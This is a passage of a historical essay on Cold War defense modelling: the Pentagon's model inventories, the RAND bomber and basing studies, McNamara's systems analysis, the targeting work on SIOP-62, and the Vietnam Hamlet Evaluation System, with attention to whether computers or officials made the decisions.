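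Admirers and critics both assumed that the simulation had worked. Kennedy won the popular vote by fewer than 120,000 votes out of almost 69 million, a margin so small that almost anything in the campaign might have made the difference. To show that Simulmatics did, someone would have to find something Kennedy did only because of its reports, and then show that it moved votes. The Houston speech doesn't meet the first condition. The company's later history doesn't suggest that it could steer people reliably. Digital Trends reports that it went on to try to stop communism in Vietnam, claimed that it could predict race riots, and was bankrupt by August 1970.

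### What happened to the results

By 1970 the Defense Department had hundreds of models, and Congress wanted to know what it was getting for the money. Martin Shubik, an economist at Yale, and Garry Brewer, a social scientist at RAND, found about 450 active models, simulations and games in military catalogs. With GAO's help they sent a 70-page questionnaire to the people most familiar with 135 of them and received 132 usable replies. They estimated that the whole inventory had cost $130 million to $140 million to build.

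Few of the 132 concerned grand strategy. Fifty-nine evaluated weapons and other technical matters, 38 analyzed the structure of forces and 24 dealt with doctrine. Only one was mainly about diplomacy or international relations. GAO had earlier asked the services for data on their "war games" and learned that they played almost none.

Shubik and Brewer had trouble finding out whether the models influenced anything. They asked how many briefings each model had led to, reasoning that a briefing at least showed that somebody was interested. Respondents reported briefings for 61 models and none for 15, and did not know for the other 56. These answers do not support the survey's conclusion that half the models had produced no briefing. According to comments on what the briefings were for, one model had supplied information on the performance of the F-15 fighter, another had been used in choosing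 weapons for a Navy frigate, and a third, AREA DOMINATION II, had led to no decisions.

More worrying, 27 of the 132 respondents either gave no answer about their model's purpose or were not very confident of it. For 45 percent of the models, nobody had tested how much the results changed when the inputs did. That test would reveal the break-even point at 1.56 in the Lanchester example. About 40 percent of the models had never had an outside review.

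GAO's 1980 report drew on more than 900 technical reports and articles. The Defense Department estimated at the time that its quantitative studies cost about $250 million a year. The auditors concluded that groups of studies gradually built agreement on major issues, with an influence that was "apparently strong", but that no single model or analysis drove an individual decision. The Pentagon played down the models further, replying that their workings were seldom seen by anyone above the director of a study, who judged how far to trust the results, and that only the study reached senior officials.

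This is good evidence that the models did not decide in the strict sense, though the Pentagon had an interest in saying so. It is weaker evidence that officials had a chance to refuse, because the study director could unintentionally hide a model's faults from them. The office of the Secretary of Defense once used a model called LULEJIAN to calculate how many tanks the country should hold in reserve for a war. A single analyst controlled the model throughout, and the result went to senior officials in an issue paper. The office's version of the model differed greatly from the published one, and the only record of the changes was the analyst's personal notes. The officials therefore could not check the number of tanks, just as generals could not check Project SCOOP's plans.

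Users did not always notice when a model was wrong. ATLAS, a model of ground and air combat that its builders documented in 1969, led to a second model, GACAM I, in 1971. In both, the equations for air support of ground troops canceled out, so a planner who ran either model to see whether the Army needed more air support would have found that it had no effect on who won. Nobody noticed the error until 1973.

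Similar criticism continued long afterwards. *The Base of Sand Problem*, a RAND paper by Davis and Blumenthal that grew out of an early 1990 draft, called the Defense Department's approach to combat models "fatally flawed".

### Teaching and persuading

Defenders of gaming can reply that a game can be useful without deciding anything. A player who has to act for North Vietnam for three days may learn something about it that he would have missed in a report. Goldhamer and Speier counted education among the main benefits of RAND's games, and Shubik and Brewer thought a general or admiral might remember what he learned in an exercise he had played himself.

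This is a reasonable defense of games with players, but it covers little of what the Pentagon was paying for. Respondents to the 1972 survey listed teaching or training as the main use of four of the 132 models. Free-form games for the Joint Chiefs, which might have Cabinet officials and four-star officers as players, seldom cost more than $10,000 apart from the players' time. Most of the money went to computer models that junior and middle-ranking officers built with contractors, and senior people had the least to do with those.

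The evidence that games persuaded anyone is mixed. Shubik and Brewer suspected that a good briefing or a single exercise with high-level players might have influenced policy more than most of the multimillion-dollar models, but added that perhaps neither had made any difference. The Sigma games had high-level players, and the United States escalated anyway. Computer simulations were easier to sell because they looked scientific and supplied plenty of material for briefings. Shubik and Brewer complained that a model builder could support almost any point of view by choosing suitable guesses, and that advocates were doing so. Simulations used this way gave senior officials a reason to approve what a service already wanted.

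Even a poor model can support a sound conclusion if people use it carefully, and *Six Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* describes logically valid ways of doing this. In the Lanchester table, for example, Blue wins under both the square law and the linear law as long as Red's effectiveness is below 1.25. If every expert agrees that it is no higher than 1.2, a commander can rely on that result without knowing which law is right. If the experts' guesses run from 1.2 to 2, he learns that the answer depends on something nobody knows, which is also useful. In both cases he needs to see the results for a whole range of assumptions. A briefing that gives him only the row for 1.5 under one law leaves out what he needs to make up his own mind.

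## Did systems analysis leave defense choices to computers?

Few combat models reached anyone beyond the officers and contractors who ran them, but systems analysis went to the generals who chose the bombers and, from 1961, to the Secretary of Defense. The method, developed at RAND around 1950, compares whole weapon systems or policies by their costs and effects under stated assumptions. RAND's analysts relied heavily on computation in one early study, and in another they used arithmetic that an officer could follow in a briefing.

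### Paxson's bombers

The Air Force wanted to know what kind of bomber it should build to attack the Soviet Union with atomic bombs. Edwin Paxson, a RAND mathematician, led a study of the question, which appeared in 1950. His team left almost everything open, including the airplane's engine, size, speed and altitude, how many to buy, and how to send them in. Historians usually say the team compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs.

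For each combination, the team estimated how many aircraft would get through the Soviet defenses and how much damage they would do. The best combination was the one that did the most damage for a given budget and stock of bomb material. The winning airplane was a turboprop, which has turbine engines that drive propellers. It was slower than a pure jet but cheaper, so the Air Force could send a great many, most of them decoys without atomic bombs, to wear out the defenses.

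The result depended heavily on that definition of "best". Suppose, with invented figures, that the budget buys either 100 fast jets, of which the defenders shoot down 30 percent, or 250 turboprops, of which they shoot down 60 percent. Seventy jets reach their targets, compared with 100 turboprops, so the turboprops do more damage for the money, but they also lose 150 crews instead of 30.

The Air Force rejected Paxson's airplane. Its generals, many of them former bomber pilots, noticed that the study gave no value to the crews' lives, and they also wanted speed and altitude. Boeing had compared turboprop and turbojet versions of the B-52, the next heavy bomber (Mandeles, 1998, *The Development of the B-52 and Jet Propulsion*), and the Air Force had settled on jets in 1948. B-52s did later carry a small decoy missile called Quail, and *Early RAND* (Digby, 2001), a collection of staff memories,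 lists decoys among the changes that owed much to RAND's early work.

The study needed more computing than anyone could supply in 1950, according to Fisher and Walker's *Operations Research and the RAND Corporation*. That need helped prompt RAND to build its own computer, JOHNNIAC, which was not ready until about 1954. It also encouraged the mathematician Richard Bellman to develop dynamic programming, a way of planning a series of steps by working backward from the last one. Paxson's staff had to use punched-card calculators and simplified equations. No general could have reworked their 400,000 comparisons, but none needed to, because the objection about the crews was to the question the study asked, not to its arithmetic.

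### Wohlstetter's bases

Albert Wohlstetter, a logician by training, began his study in the summer of 1951 with a question from the Air Staff about where to base bombers. RAND later recorded that General Vandenberg, the chief of staff, asked for faster results in 1952, and that the team finished the first phase in 1953.

The force planned for 1956 consisted mainly of about 1,600 B-47 jets. A B-47 could attack a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refueling, but the Soviet industrial heartland was 3,300 to more than 6,000 miles from the American bases. The Air Force therefore meant to move its B-47s to about 70 overseas bases when war began.

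*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared four ways for American bombers to reach the Soviet Union. The bombers could fly from overseas bases close to the Soviet Union, from overseas bases farther back, from the United States with refueling by tanker aircraft, or from the United States with brief stops overseas to refuel on the ground.

Tankers were very expensive, because a bomber that needs several refuelings needs several tankers. The B-47 system cost three times as much at a radius of 3,600 miles as at 1,750 miles, and ten times as much at 5,200 miles. Equipping a refueling base, by contrast, added about 15 percent to the three-year cost of a bomber wing in the United States. A campaign to destroy 80 percent of a set of Soviet industrial targets would have cost 3.2 times as much with tankers alone as with ground refueling.

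The analysts tilted the comparison toward the tanker system by leaving out bombers that would be lost because of repeated meetings with tankers in the air, and the system still came out worse. RAND people called such a comparison "a fortiori". If an option loses even when the assumptions favor it, a critic can't rescue it by saying the analysts were unfair, and an officer could check that reasoning without a computer.

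The decisive argument against operating from overseas was that Soviet aircraft could reach the bases there with little warning and destroy most of the bombers with a small number of atomic bombs. The bases at home were in danger too. Wohlstetter and his colleagues estimated that 120 Soviet bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers at home if warning was inadequate, but less than 20 percent if the crews had time to fly away. If all 1,600 were at home, about 320 would survive in the first case and at least 1,280 in the second. To have 1,280 left without adequate warning, at the same rate of loss, the Air Force would have needed 6,400.

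Wohlstetter's team recommended the fourth system: bombers based in the United States, refueling briefly on the ground overseas, and ready to evacuate. The team wanted a continuous statistical count of unknown aircraft on the radar network to trigger the evacuation automatically, without waiting for a commander to decide. The trigger would be sensitive enough to go off by mistake two or three times a year, which would give the crews practice. This was the closest either study came to handing over a decision. In the strict sense, the formula would have decided, but it could only send bombers away from their bases, and the same list of recommendations separated evacuation from the plan for attack. In 1980, when false numbers appeared on SAC's screen, a duty officer still gave the order to respond.

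The team gave 92 briefings, by the usual count. RAND prepared its people for them in internal sessions where colleagues attacked the data and the model and pointed out missing variables. Charles Carey, a contributor to Digby's collection, remembered these sessions as "verbal battlefields". RAND also took some of the Air Force's objections into account. A force based overseas could fly more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as one based at home. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) acknowledged in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* that RAND's formal analyses had mostly left out the timing of campaigns, although the Air Force cared about it a great deal.

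The Air Force adopted much of the recommendation, but it is unclear how much it would have done anyway. It already planned to fly its heavy bombers from home bases with stops overseas, and by 1954 it had adopted refueling bases for some B-47 wings. Wohlstetter's advice was also easier to accept than Paxson's because it concerned where to base airplanes the generals already wanted.

In RAND's *On the Value of Overseas Bases*, a later reply to a general who thought he undervalued the bases, Wohlstetter pointed out that he had dealt with only one of their functions and that they also had important political and economic ones. The recommended defenses also had a short life. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned that these defenses would be useless against ballistic missiles that arrived with essentially no warning.

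### From options to a decision

Robert McNamara brought this kind of comparison into the Secretary's office in 1961. Charles Hitch, who had led RAND's economists, had argued in a book with Roland McKean that defense planning was partly a problem of using scarce resources well. McNamara agreed and made Hitch his comptroller. He also hired younger analysts, the "Whiz Kids". Kent, an Air Force officer who worked in the Pentagon at the time, writes in *Thinking About America's Defense* that they came from "places like RAND". One of these analysts, the RAND economist Alain Enthoven, ran systems analysis under Hitch and in 1965 became an assistant secretary with his own office.

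Before then, each service had largely planned its own forces within a budget ceiling, so nobody had to compare an Air Force missile with a Navy missile meant for the same job. Hitch's Planning, Programming, and Budgeting System (PPBS) grouped weapons by purpose, so long-range missiles and bombers went into one program, whichever service owned them.

When McNamara was deciding how many Minuteman missiles to buy, for example, the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent him the number they wanted. Enthoven's analysts set out several larger and smaller alternatives. For each one, they estimated the full cost, including crews and maintenance for years ahead, and what the force could do after a Soviet attack. The results went into a Draft Presidential Memorandum, a paper of perhaps a few dozen pages that gave the alternatives, the reasoning and a proposed choice.

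McNamara sent the draft to the services and the Joint Chiefs, who replied in writing, often angrily. He sometimes then changed the number before the paper went to the president. Once the president approved, the decision became part of a five-year program that listed forces and their costs, and the next annual budget had to match it. The Chiefs could still take a disagreement to the president, and the services could take theirs, less openly, to friends in Congress.

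Computers held the tables of the five-year program and helped with some estimates of effectiveness, but they were not central to systems analysis. Enthoven told fellow economists in 1963 that his office mostly used economic theory that students learn in their second year of college. In the terms used for SEAC and SAGE, the computers calculated, the analysts recommended, and McNamara had months to reject their recommendations.

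### Where the curve flattens

The best-known calculation from the office concerns deterrence, the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening unbearable retaliation. Enthoven and his colleague Wayne Smith published it in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). It estimates the damage a given number of one-megaton warheads would do to the Soviet Union, assuming its projected 1972 population of 247 million.

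| Warheads delivered | Deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 52 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 74 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 96 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,200 | 109 | 44% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 116 | 47% | 77% |

The first 100 warheads kill 37 million people. Between 400 and 800, each additional 100 kills about 5.5 million more, and between 1,200 and 1,600 fewer than 2 million. The hypothetical attacker hits the largest cities first, so later warheads fall on smaller and smaller towns. (This was a yardstick for the size of the force, not the list of targets in the actual war plan.)

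Industrial damage levels off much sooner than deaths. Going from 200 warheads to 400 destroys only another 4 percent of industry, and the next 1,200 add one percentage point. Anyone who cares only about factories could stop at 200. Deaths keep rising to the end of the table, with no sharp bend. The arithmetic shows that each warhead adds less damage than the one before, but not when the gain becomes too small to justify the cost.

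McNamara supplied that part. In 1965 he told Congress that destroying a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and about two-thirds of its industry would eliminate the country as a major power for many years. By 1968 his standard was a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of industry. By interpolation from the table, meeting the population part of the earlier standard takes roughly 290 to 550 warheads, and the later one 180 to 290. The requirement fell because McNamara had changed his estimate of what would deter Soviet leaders, not because the physics had changed. He could not check that estimate by calculating blast damage.

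The table counts warheads *delivered*, so a planner must also decide how many to own. That depends on guesses about how many would survive a Soviet first strike, work properly and get past any defenses. If half survive, 80 percent of those work and 90 percent of those get through, the United States must own about 1,110 warheads to deliver 400 (400 ÷ 0.36). If only a quarter survive, it must own twice as many. A cautious planner can justify a force of almost any size by lowering these percentages.

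Enthoven and Smith wrote that the main reason for stopping at 1,000 Minutemen and 41 missile submarines was that more would not have been worth the cost. That is probably only part of the explanation. McNamara settled on 1,000 Minutemen late in 1964, when the Air Force wanted more and some White House advisers thought fewer would be enough. The political scientist Desmond Ball, in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), attributed the size of the missile force largely to bargaining among the administration, the services and Congress. Calculations of diminishing returns helped McNamara resist larger numbers, but they could not have produced 1,000 rather than 800 or 1,200.

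### The quarrel over numbers

Military critics thought the new methods put clever young civilians above men who had commanded in war. Thomas White, a retired Air Force chief of staff, wrote in 1963 that he was apprehensive of the "pipe-smoking, tree-full-of-owls type" of defense intellectual then arriving in Washington. He had been open to analysts as chief, when he asked to hear RAND's Herman Kahn on nuclear war and afterward requested copies of the report. But by 1963, analysts who had advised the Air Force were working for the secretary of defense, who could overrule it.

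A deeper complaint was that relying on numbers leads officials to neglect what is hard to put in a cost table, such as morale, surprise, the quality of a commander and the politics of an ally. A busy official may forget these factors or treat them as excuses. Many people later made the same complaint about the statistics of the Vietnam War. Some analysts shared this concern. A planned 1957 RAND textbook on military planning was to include a chapter on "Ten Common Pitfalls", and Carey, who admired RAND, ended his memoir with verses asking what "Numbers in! Numbers out!" had to do with truth, and whether the method might serve as a "tech-alibi".

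Edwards takes the argument further in *Eindämmung*. He writes that because nobody could use nuclear weapons without catastrophe, planners had to rely on assumptions, calculations and invented rules of engagement, until the simulated war mattered more than the weapons. The damage table fits this account, since its purpose was to describe a war that its makers hoped to prevent.

Enthoven replied that somebody had to choose the number of missiles anyway, and that a general who asked for 2,000 was also using a number, without showing where it came from. Written analysis let opponents find and attack weak assumptions. He also denied that experience settled questions about nuclear war. In a story often told about him, he cut off an Air Force general by saying, "I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have."

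The story may have been embellished, but its point is sound for nuclear war. It is much weaker for questions such as how soldiers behave under fire or how long a truck lasts in the jungle, where officers knew things that economists didn't. Enthoven's claim about openness also holds only when analysts state their assumptions in the paper that officials read, and they did not do this for the LULEJIAN tank reserve.

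### The B-70

McNamara's decision on the B-70 is a fair test, because the Air Force wanted it more than almost anything else. The B-70 was a bomber designed to fly at three times the speed of sound, about 13 miles up. On March 8, 1961, less than two months after taking office, McNamara asked the Air Force to compare a B-70 force with the alternatives. This comparison was one of about a hundred numbered studies he ordered that month.

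The Air Force answered on March 21 with *Project No. 13 (Comparison of Proposed B-70 Force With Alternatives)* (1961), which described how the missiles and aircraft of the late 1960s would operate together and discussed in detail the cost and effectiveness of forces with and without the B-70. This gives some support to Enthoven, because the Air Force had to defend its preferred bomber against alternatives in terms that a civilian could question.

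A week later President Kennedy told Congress that the B-70 would continue only as a small number of experimental prototypes. McNamara's reasons did not depend on precise calculation. Missiles would reach their targets far sooner and were easier to protect. The B-70 would be as exposed on the ground as any other bomber, and Soviet radar would detect it at high altitude. Soviet missiles had shot down an American U-2 spy plane at great height the year before.

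One week was too short for the Air Force's figures to change many minds, so McNamara had probably already decided. This supports the critics' suspicion that he used analysis to justify decisions he had already made. But it is hard to blame the decision on civilians who did not understand war. Dwight Eisenhower, who had commanded the Allied armies in Europe, cut the B-70 program sharply in 1959, before any of the Whiz Kids arrived, and for much the same reason. He thought missiles were making the bomber obsolete.

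The Air Force's strongest arguments for the B-70 concerned advantages that were hard to quantify. A bomber crew could look for targets that had moved, report what it saw, and turn back if the president changed his mind. McNamara answered that the B-52, armed with a new missile called Skybolt, could keep those advantages for much less money. Then, in December 1962, he canceled Skybolt, citing its cost and poor test results. Officers who had lost the B-70 partly because of Skybolt had reason to feel that the comparison had been a trap, although each cancellation made sense on its own.

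McNamara also had to defend the choice in person. In 1962 Carl Vinson, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, tried to order the administration to spend $491 million on a version of the airplane that could search for targets and strike them. Kennedy talked him out of it during a walk in the White House garden, and McNamara agreed to study the matter again. Congress voted extra money, but McNamara declined to spend most of it. North American Aviation built two B-70s, and one crashed in 1966.

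## Did a computer choose the targets in the first American nuclear war plan?

In the autumn of 1960, a staff of about 300 at SAC's headquarters near Omaha, Nebraska, chose the targets for the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62. It was the first plan to combine the nuclear forces of SAC, the Navy and the overseas commands. The staff used computers at many stages, but officers decided what counted as a target, how much it was worth and how certain its destruction had to be. They also replaced some of the computers' results with their own judgment.

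### Why the work went to Omaha

Until then SAC and the commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific had each planned their own nuclear attacks. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the text of a briefing for President Kennedy, as of early 1960 SAC was to strike about half of the scheduled targets and the other commanders the rest. More than one commander often had an interest in the same target.

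Thomas Gates, Eisenhower's last Secretary of Defense, thought only SAC could write a single plan. He told the president that SAC had spent a lot of time on targeting and could afford "elaborate computers", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations, argued against the proposal in front of Eisenhower for two hours on August 11, 1960. According to Burke's own account, in the State Department's *Draft Memorandum for the Record*, the president generally sided with Gates but agreed to see a plan before making a final decision. Five days later, Gates set up the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff under General Thomas Power, who also commanded SAC. U.S. Strategic Command, SAC's successor, still gives SAC's computing power as a reason for the staff's location.

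Burke thought the data mattered more than the machines. In the National Security Archive's *Admiral Burke's Conversation With Secretary Franke* (1960), a transcript from the day after the meeting, he told the Secretary of the Navy that nobody would be able to stop SAC, because its people would be "the only ones who have the figures". He expected them to use the figures to justify thousands of Minuteman missiles. He said the Navy could check the target list fairly quickly if SAC handed over its records and machine cards. Burke was not neutral, since the Navy's Polaris submarines competed with SAC's missiles for money and targets.

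### From 80,000 targets to about 1,000 aiming points

Officials in Washington set the rules for choosing targets. In February 1960 Eisenhower approved a secret study's conclusion that the United States should attack a mix of military targets and cities. Gates's draft policy that August, enclosed in *Letter From Gates to Goodpaster*, called for destroying the Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces and main control centers, and enough industry to paralyze the economy. It also set the required levels of damage.

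The staff started from the Bombing Encyclopedia, an intelligence list of more than 80,000 potential targets, and cut it to 3,729 installations. Many of these stood close together, so 1,060 aiming points covered them all. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007), a collection of declassified histories, gives 1,043 aiming points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union. The difference may come from later revisions.

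The staff ranked installations by points. SAC already had one scale for military targets, ALFA, and another for cities and industry, BRAVO. The two were not mathematically compatible because neither showed how many steel mills were worth one bomber base, so the staff invented a combined scale, OMEGA. Burke, in *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers*, called these points "an arbitrary judgment" with no real mathematical validity. The Omaha staff, with about four months to finish, simply chose weights, whereas officials failed to agree on any for the Vietnam victory index.

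The Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) gives the best description of the computers' part. It covers the next plan, SIOP-63, but probably fits the first plan fairly well too, because the Pacific commander's representative on the staff complained that the procedures had hardly changed. A computer grouped neighboring installations into "target islands", then searched for the fewest aiming points that would do the required damage.

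Suppose an airfield, a rail yard and a factory lie at miles 0, 6 and 10 along a road, and a weapon does severe damage out to five miles. One weapon aimed at mile 5 reaches all three. If the radius is only four miles, it takes two weapons. A computer can search for such aiming points much faster than a clerk with a map and a compass. But the best point may be in a neighborhood that nobody had put on a target list. Finding these points is probably the closest the computers came to choosing what to hit, though officers could review the aiming points.

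Officers matched weapons to aiming points one sortie (a single aircraft or missile) at a time. They took an aiming point from the priority list, studied the defenses, drew a route and allowed for the ways the sortie might fail. If the sortie was unlikely to succeed, they changed the route or tried another sortie. The results went onto punched cards, which the commands used to write detailed flight plans.

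A computer then checked the arrival times for conflicts, because a bomber that arrived just after another bomber's weapon went off would fly into the explosion. SIOP-62 had up to 3,267 weapons, or about 5.3 million possible pairs. Only weapons meant for nearby places at nearby times could conflict, but finding them by hand would have taken a long time. Planners gave bombers spare fuel so that they could speed up or wait, according to rules that a committee in Omaha approved on September 14. Blouin and Ingelido circulated these rules to the Joint Chiefs in *Note From the Secretaries to the JCS*. The result was a timing sheet for each sortie, and Burr thinks the plan was essentially a stack of these sheets.

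SAC officially activated a new IBM 7090, one of the fastest computers then available, on October 24, 1960, according to CriticalPast (1960), an archive of historical film. The plan was approved less than six weeks later, so older machines probably did at least part of the work.

### The arithmetic of assurance

The number of weapons depended heavily on how certain the planners wanted to be of destroying a target. If each weapon has a 60 percent chance of destroying it, two weapons both fail 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of the time, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 84 percent. With *n* weapons, each with a chance *p*, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 60 percent each, three weapons give 93.6 percent and four give 97.4 percent. A rule that requires 97 percent therefore requires four weapons, although the fourth adds less than four percentage points.

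Gates's draft required a 90 percent probability of severe damage to nuclear forces and major control centers, and at least a 75 percent assurance that the necessary weapons would reach the point of release. At those minimums, if no weapons beyond the necessary ones arrived, the overall chance of severe damage would be 0.75 × 0.9, or about 68 percent. The staff in Omaha went well beyond the minimums. According to SAC's history, assurance of delivery averaged 85 percent. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reports a 95 percent standard for destroying targets that directly threatened the United States, and cites evidence from the historian David Rosenberg that the staff sought up to 97 percent for the first 200 aiming points.

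The table shows how many weapons each figure requires, depending on how likely one weapon is to succeed.

| Required chance | One weapon succeeds 80% of the time | 60% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 85% | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 95% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 97% | 3 | 4 | 7 |

If each weapon has a 60 percent chance of destroying its target, raising the required probability of destruction from 75 to 97 percent doubles the number of weapons needed. Burke noted that planners had little data on the new missiles, so they rated them cautiously and assigned many to each target, with an aircraft as a backup for each missile. Given the same figures, a computer and a clerk would calculate the same number of weapons. Officers had set the required probability and had usually estimated each weapon's chance of success.

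The formula also assumes that the weapons fail independently. If four bombers fly the same route past the same missile battery, they may all be lost, and the chance of destroying the target is closer to that of a single bomber. The planners knew this and assigned different types of weapons from different bases to the same target.

A retired Minuteman launch officer, commenting on Unredacted's article, defended this practice because only some of the bombers and early missiles were on alert at any time, so an important target needed several weapons. This is a good argument when the target is a missile base that could destroy American cities, but it is weaker for the city that George Rathjens, a scientist who reviewed the plan for the White House, described to WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster. In Omaha he asked for an atlas and picked the Soviet city he thought most resembled Hiroshima. He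 recalled that the plan gave it a weapon of four and a half megatons, about 300 times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, and three backups of more than a megaton each.

### Kistiakowsky's review

Rathjens had gone to Omaha on behalf of George Kistiakowsky, a chemist and Eisenhower's science adviser. According to the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with George Rathjens* (1986), Rathjens first made a scouting trip, then returned with Kistiakowsky and Herbert Scoville of the CIA. Power's staff briefed them from November 3 to 5, 1960, and stressed the plan's objectivity and extensive use of machine calculation.

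In *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower*, Kistiakowsky found that so many steps involved judgment that the point system and the calculations based on it seemed "of very secondary importance". He also thought some of the uses of computers might be unsound. Two very important parts of the plan were worked out by computer and then redone by judgment, so the computer results were in effect not used. Censors have removed the passages that identify these parts.

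In 1986, Rathjens instead recalled that people specified the damage and a computer code allocated the weapons. People set the goals in both accounts, and the two could both be true if officers later changed the code's allocations. Kistiakowsky's is the better evidence because he was writing soon after the briefings.

Kistiakowsky worried most about future plans. Poor calculations did little harm while there were weapons to spare, but if planners used the same methods for the smaller force that might survive a surprise attack, they would waste weapons and then produce "evidence" that the United States had too few. Burke had a similar fear, but Kistiakowsky had no missile program to protect. Kistiakowsky still advised Eisenhower to put the plan into effect as the best that could be expected. Rathjens recalled that the overkill visibly upset the president and that he expected Eisenhower to appoint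 a new SAC commander within a week, but Eisenhower did nothing.

Gates and the Joint Chiefs approved SIOP-62 in Omaha on December 2. Burke reported that they relied on Power's presentation without studying the plan, and that the target list was not yet available. He accepted the approval because Navy officers had worked on the plan. The approvers had the authority to refuse, and could have kept the old plans for a few more months. But they could not check individual targets, and officers had done much of the work they could not check.

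### Overkill

The Army, the Navy and the Atlantic and Pacific commanders all objected to the level of damage and casualties. They argued that the planners counted blast but not fire or radiation, and so assigned more weapons than necessary. Radiation was also a danger to American troops and to allies near the targets. Burke thought there was general agreement, except among Air Force officers, that the assurance standards were probably too high. He wrote that beyond a certain point more weapons reach "the flat part of the curve", where they add little damage, much like the later warheads in Enthoven's table.

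In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs estimated that the full force would kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union, 104 million in China and 2.6 million in Poland. But an American first strike would severely damage only 42 percent of the Soviet strategic forces. The plan's damage standards applied to the aiming points on the list, so they could not guarantee the destruction of weapons that had moved or that nobody had found.

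The Navy then used a simulation to test the plan, and Power received the results in early August 1961. He thought the assumptions were unrealistic and complained that civilian organizations had learned secrets about American forces. He stopped his own staff's manual war games, had the information destroyed, and asked the Joint Chiefs to stop other commands from running games that involved SAC's forces. The Navy denied any leak. The Joint Chiefs let commanders keep evaluating the parts of plans that concerned them, but barred contractors from games of current war plans. Burke had wanted SAC's cards and tapes so that outsiders could check the work, and these restrictions made such checks harder.

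### A plan that nobody could change in time

That September, during a crisis over Western access to Berlin, the Joint Chiefs briefed Kennedy on SIOP-62. The plan had 14 options, but they differed only in how much time the forces had to prepare. With no preparation, 1,004 aircraft and missiles would carry 1,685 weapons. After 14 hours or more, 2,244 would carry 3,267 weapons. Kennedy could spare the Soviet Union's Eastern European allies, apart from their air defenses, and could order that no weapons be aimed directly at cities. But the Chiefs warned him of grave risks if he carried out only part of the plan, and said there was "no effective mechanism for rapid rework" once he had given the order.

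Such a plan arguably limits a president as much as an automatic decision would. Months earlier, officers he had never met had settled the details that determined how many people would die, and the parts of the plan depended on one another. Early weapons cleared a path through the defenses for later bombers, so canceling one group of strikes could expose another. A president with only minutes to respond to a missile warning could hardly ask for something different.

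The comparison goes too far, because the plan could not be carried out without the president's authority. An automatic system would have taken away his choice to refuse as well. A slower crisis also left time to consider alternatives. Eight days before the briefing, Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff, questioned whether SIOP-62 suited the Berlin crisis in the White House's *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961). According to a summary two days later, the National Security Archive's *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), he proposed a small surprise attack on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States. Nobody can know whether the attack would have worked.

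The computers were not the main reason for the plan's rigidity, either. Eisenhower insisted on a single plan that everybody had to follow. The Joint Chiefs wanted a simple one because they expected to carry it out amid the destruction of a Soviet attack. Their chairman, Lemnitzer, argued in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, June 15* that having many options would add to the confusion and lower the chance of success.

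McNamara pressed for more choice anyway, and the next plan, SIOP-63, took effect on August 1, 1962. It divided the attack into three tasks: striking nuclear forces, other military targets away from cities, and military and industrial targets in cities. The president could choose among five combinations of these, some for use before a Soviet attack and some after warning of one. The staff needed about eight months to prepare the combinations, partly because an aircraft might have a different target in each. According to SAC's history, there were as many as 4,000 possible courses of action, but a nuclear attack might destroy the communications needed to choose among them.

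The new guidance kept the 90 percent damage standard for most nuclear targets and set no upper limit, so the overkill remained. Burr cites an estimate of about 80 weapons for the Moscow area. Richard Nixon later asked the Pentagon for smaller options, but none became available until the late 1970s and early 1980s. Computers had become many times faster by then, so the delay probably had little to do with computing speed.

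## What did the Hamlet Evaluation System and body counts measure, and who acted on them?

Nobody ever carried out the nuclear war plan, so its figures were never tested against events. During the Vietnam War, the Pentagon received new figures every month. The war had no front line, because the United States and South Vietnam were fighting the Viet Cong, the communist-led insurgents in the South, as well as regular troops from the North. The government might hold one hamlet and not the next. Officials could not agree on a single victory index in 1967, but they relied heavily on two narrower measures, the count of enemy dead and a computerized rating of hamlets that tracked pacification, the effort to bring the countryside under government control.

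Belcher's *Sensing, Territory, Population* traces the rating scheme, the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES), to October 1966, when McNamara asked the CIA for a computerized way to measure progress in the countryside. Until then, American advisers had typed narrative reports, which few people read. Two programmers and a CIA officer designed the system in two weeks, and it started in January 1967.

### One hamlet's report

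South Vietnam had 44 provinces, 235 districts and more than 11,000 hamlets, or about 48 hamlets per district. An American officer advised the Vietnamese chief of each district. Once a month, the adviser filled out a worksheet for every hamlet that the Viet Cong did not control, grading the hamlet from A (best) to E (worst) on 18 indicators.

| Half | Factor | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Viet Cong military activity | Village guerrillas; outside enemy forces; military incidents |
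| Security | Viet Cong political activity | Secret organization in the hamlet; secret organization in the village; subversive acts |
| Security | Friendly forces | Hamlet defense plan; help from outside forces; internal security |
| Development | Administration and politics | Government management; response to people's wishes; information programs |
| Development | Health, education and welfare | Medical services; schooling; welfare |
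| Development | Economy | Self-help projects; public works; economic programs |

Written guidelines described each grade, but they sometimes left gaps between grades. For education, a hamlet with a government primary school received a C if at most 75 percent of the children were enrolled, and a B if at least 90 percent were. Neither grade fit a hamlet with 80 percent enrolled.

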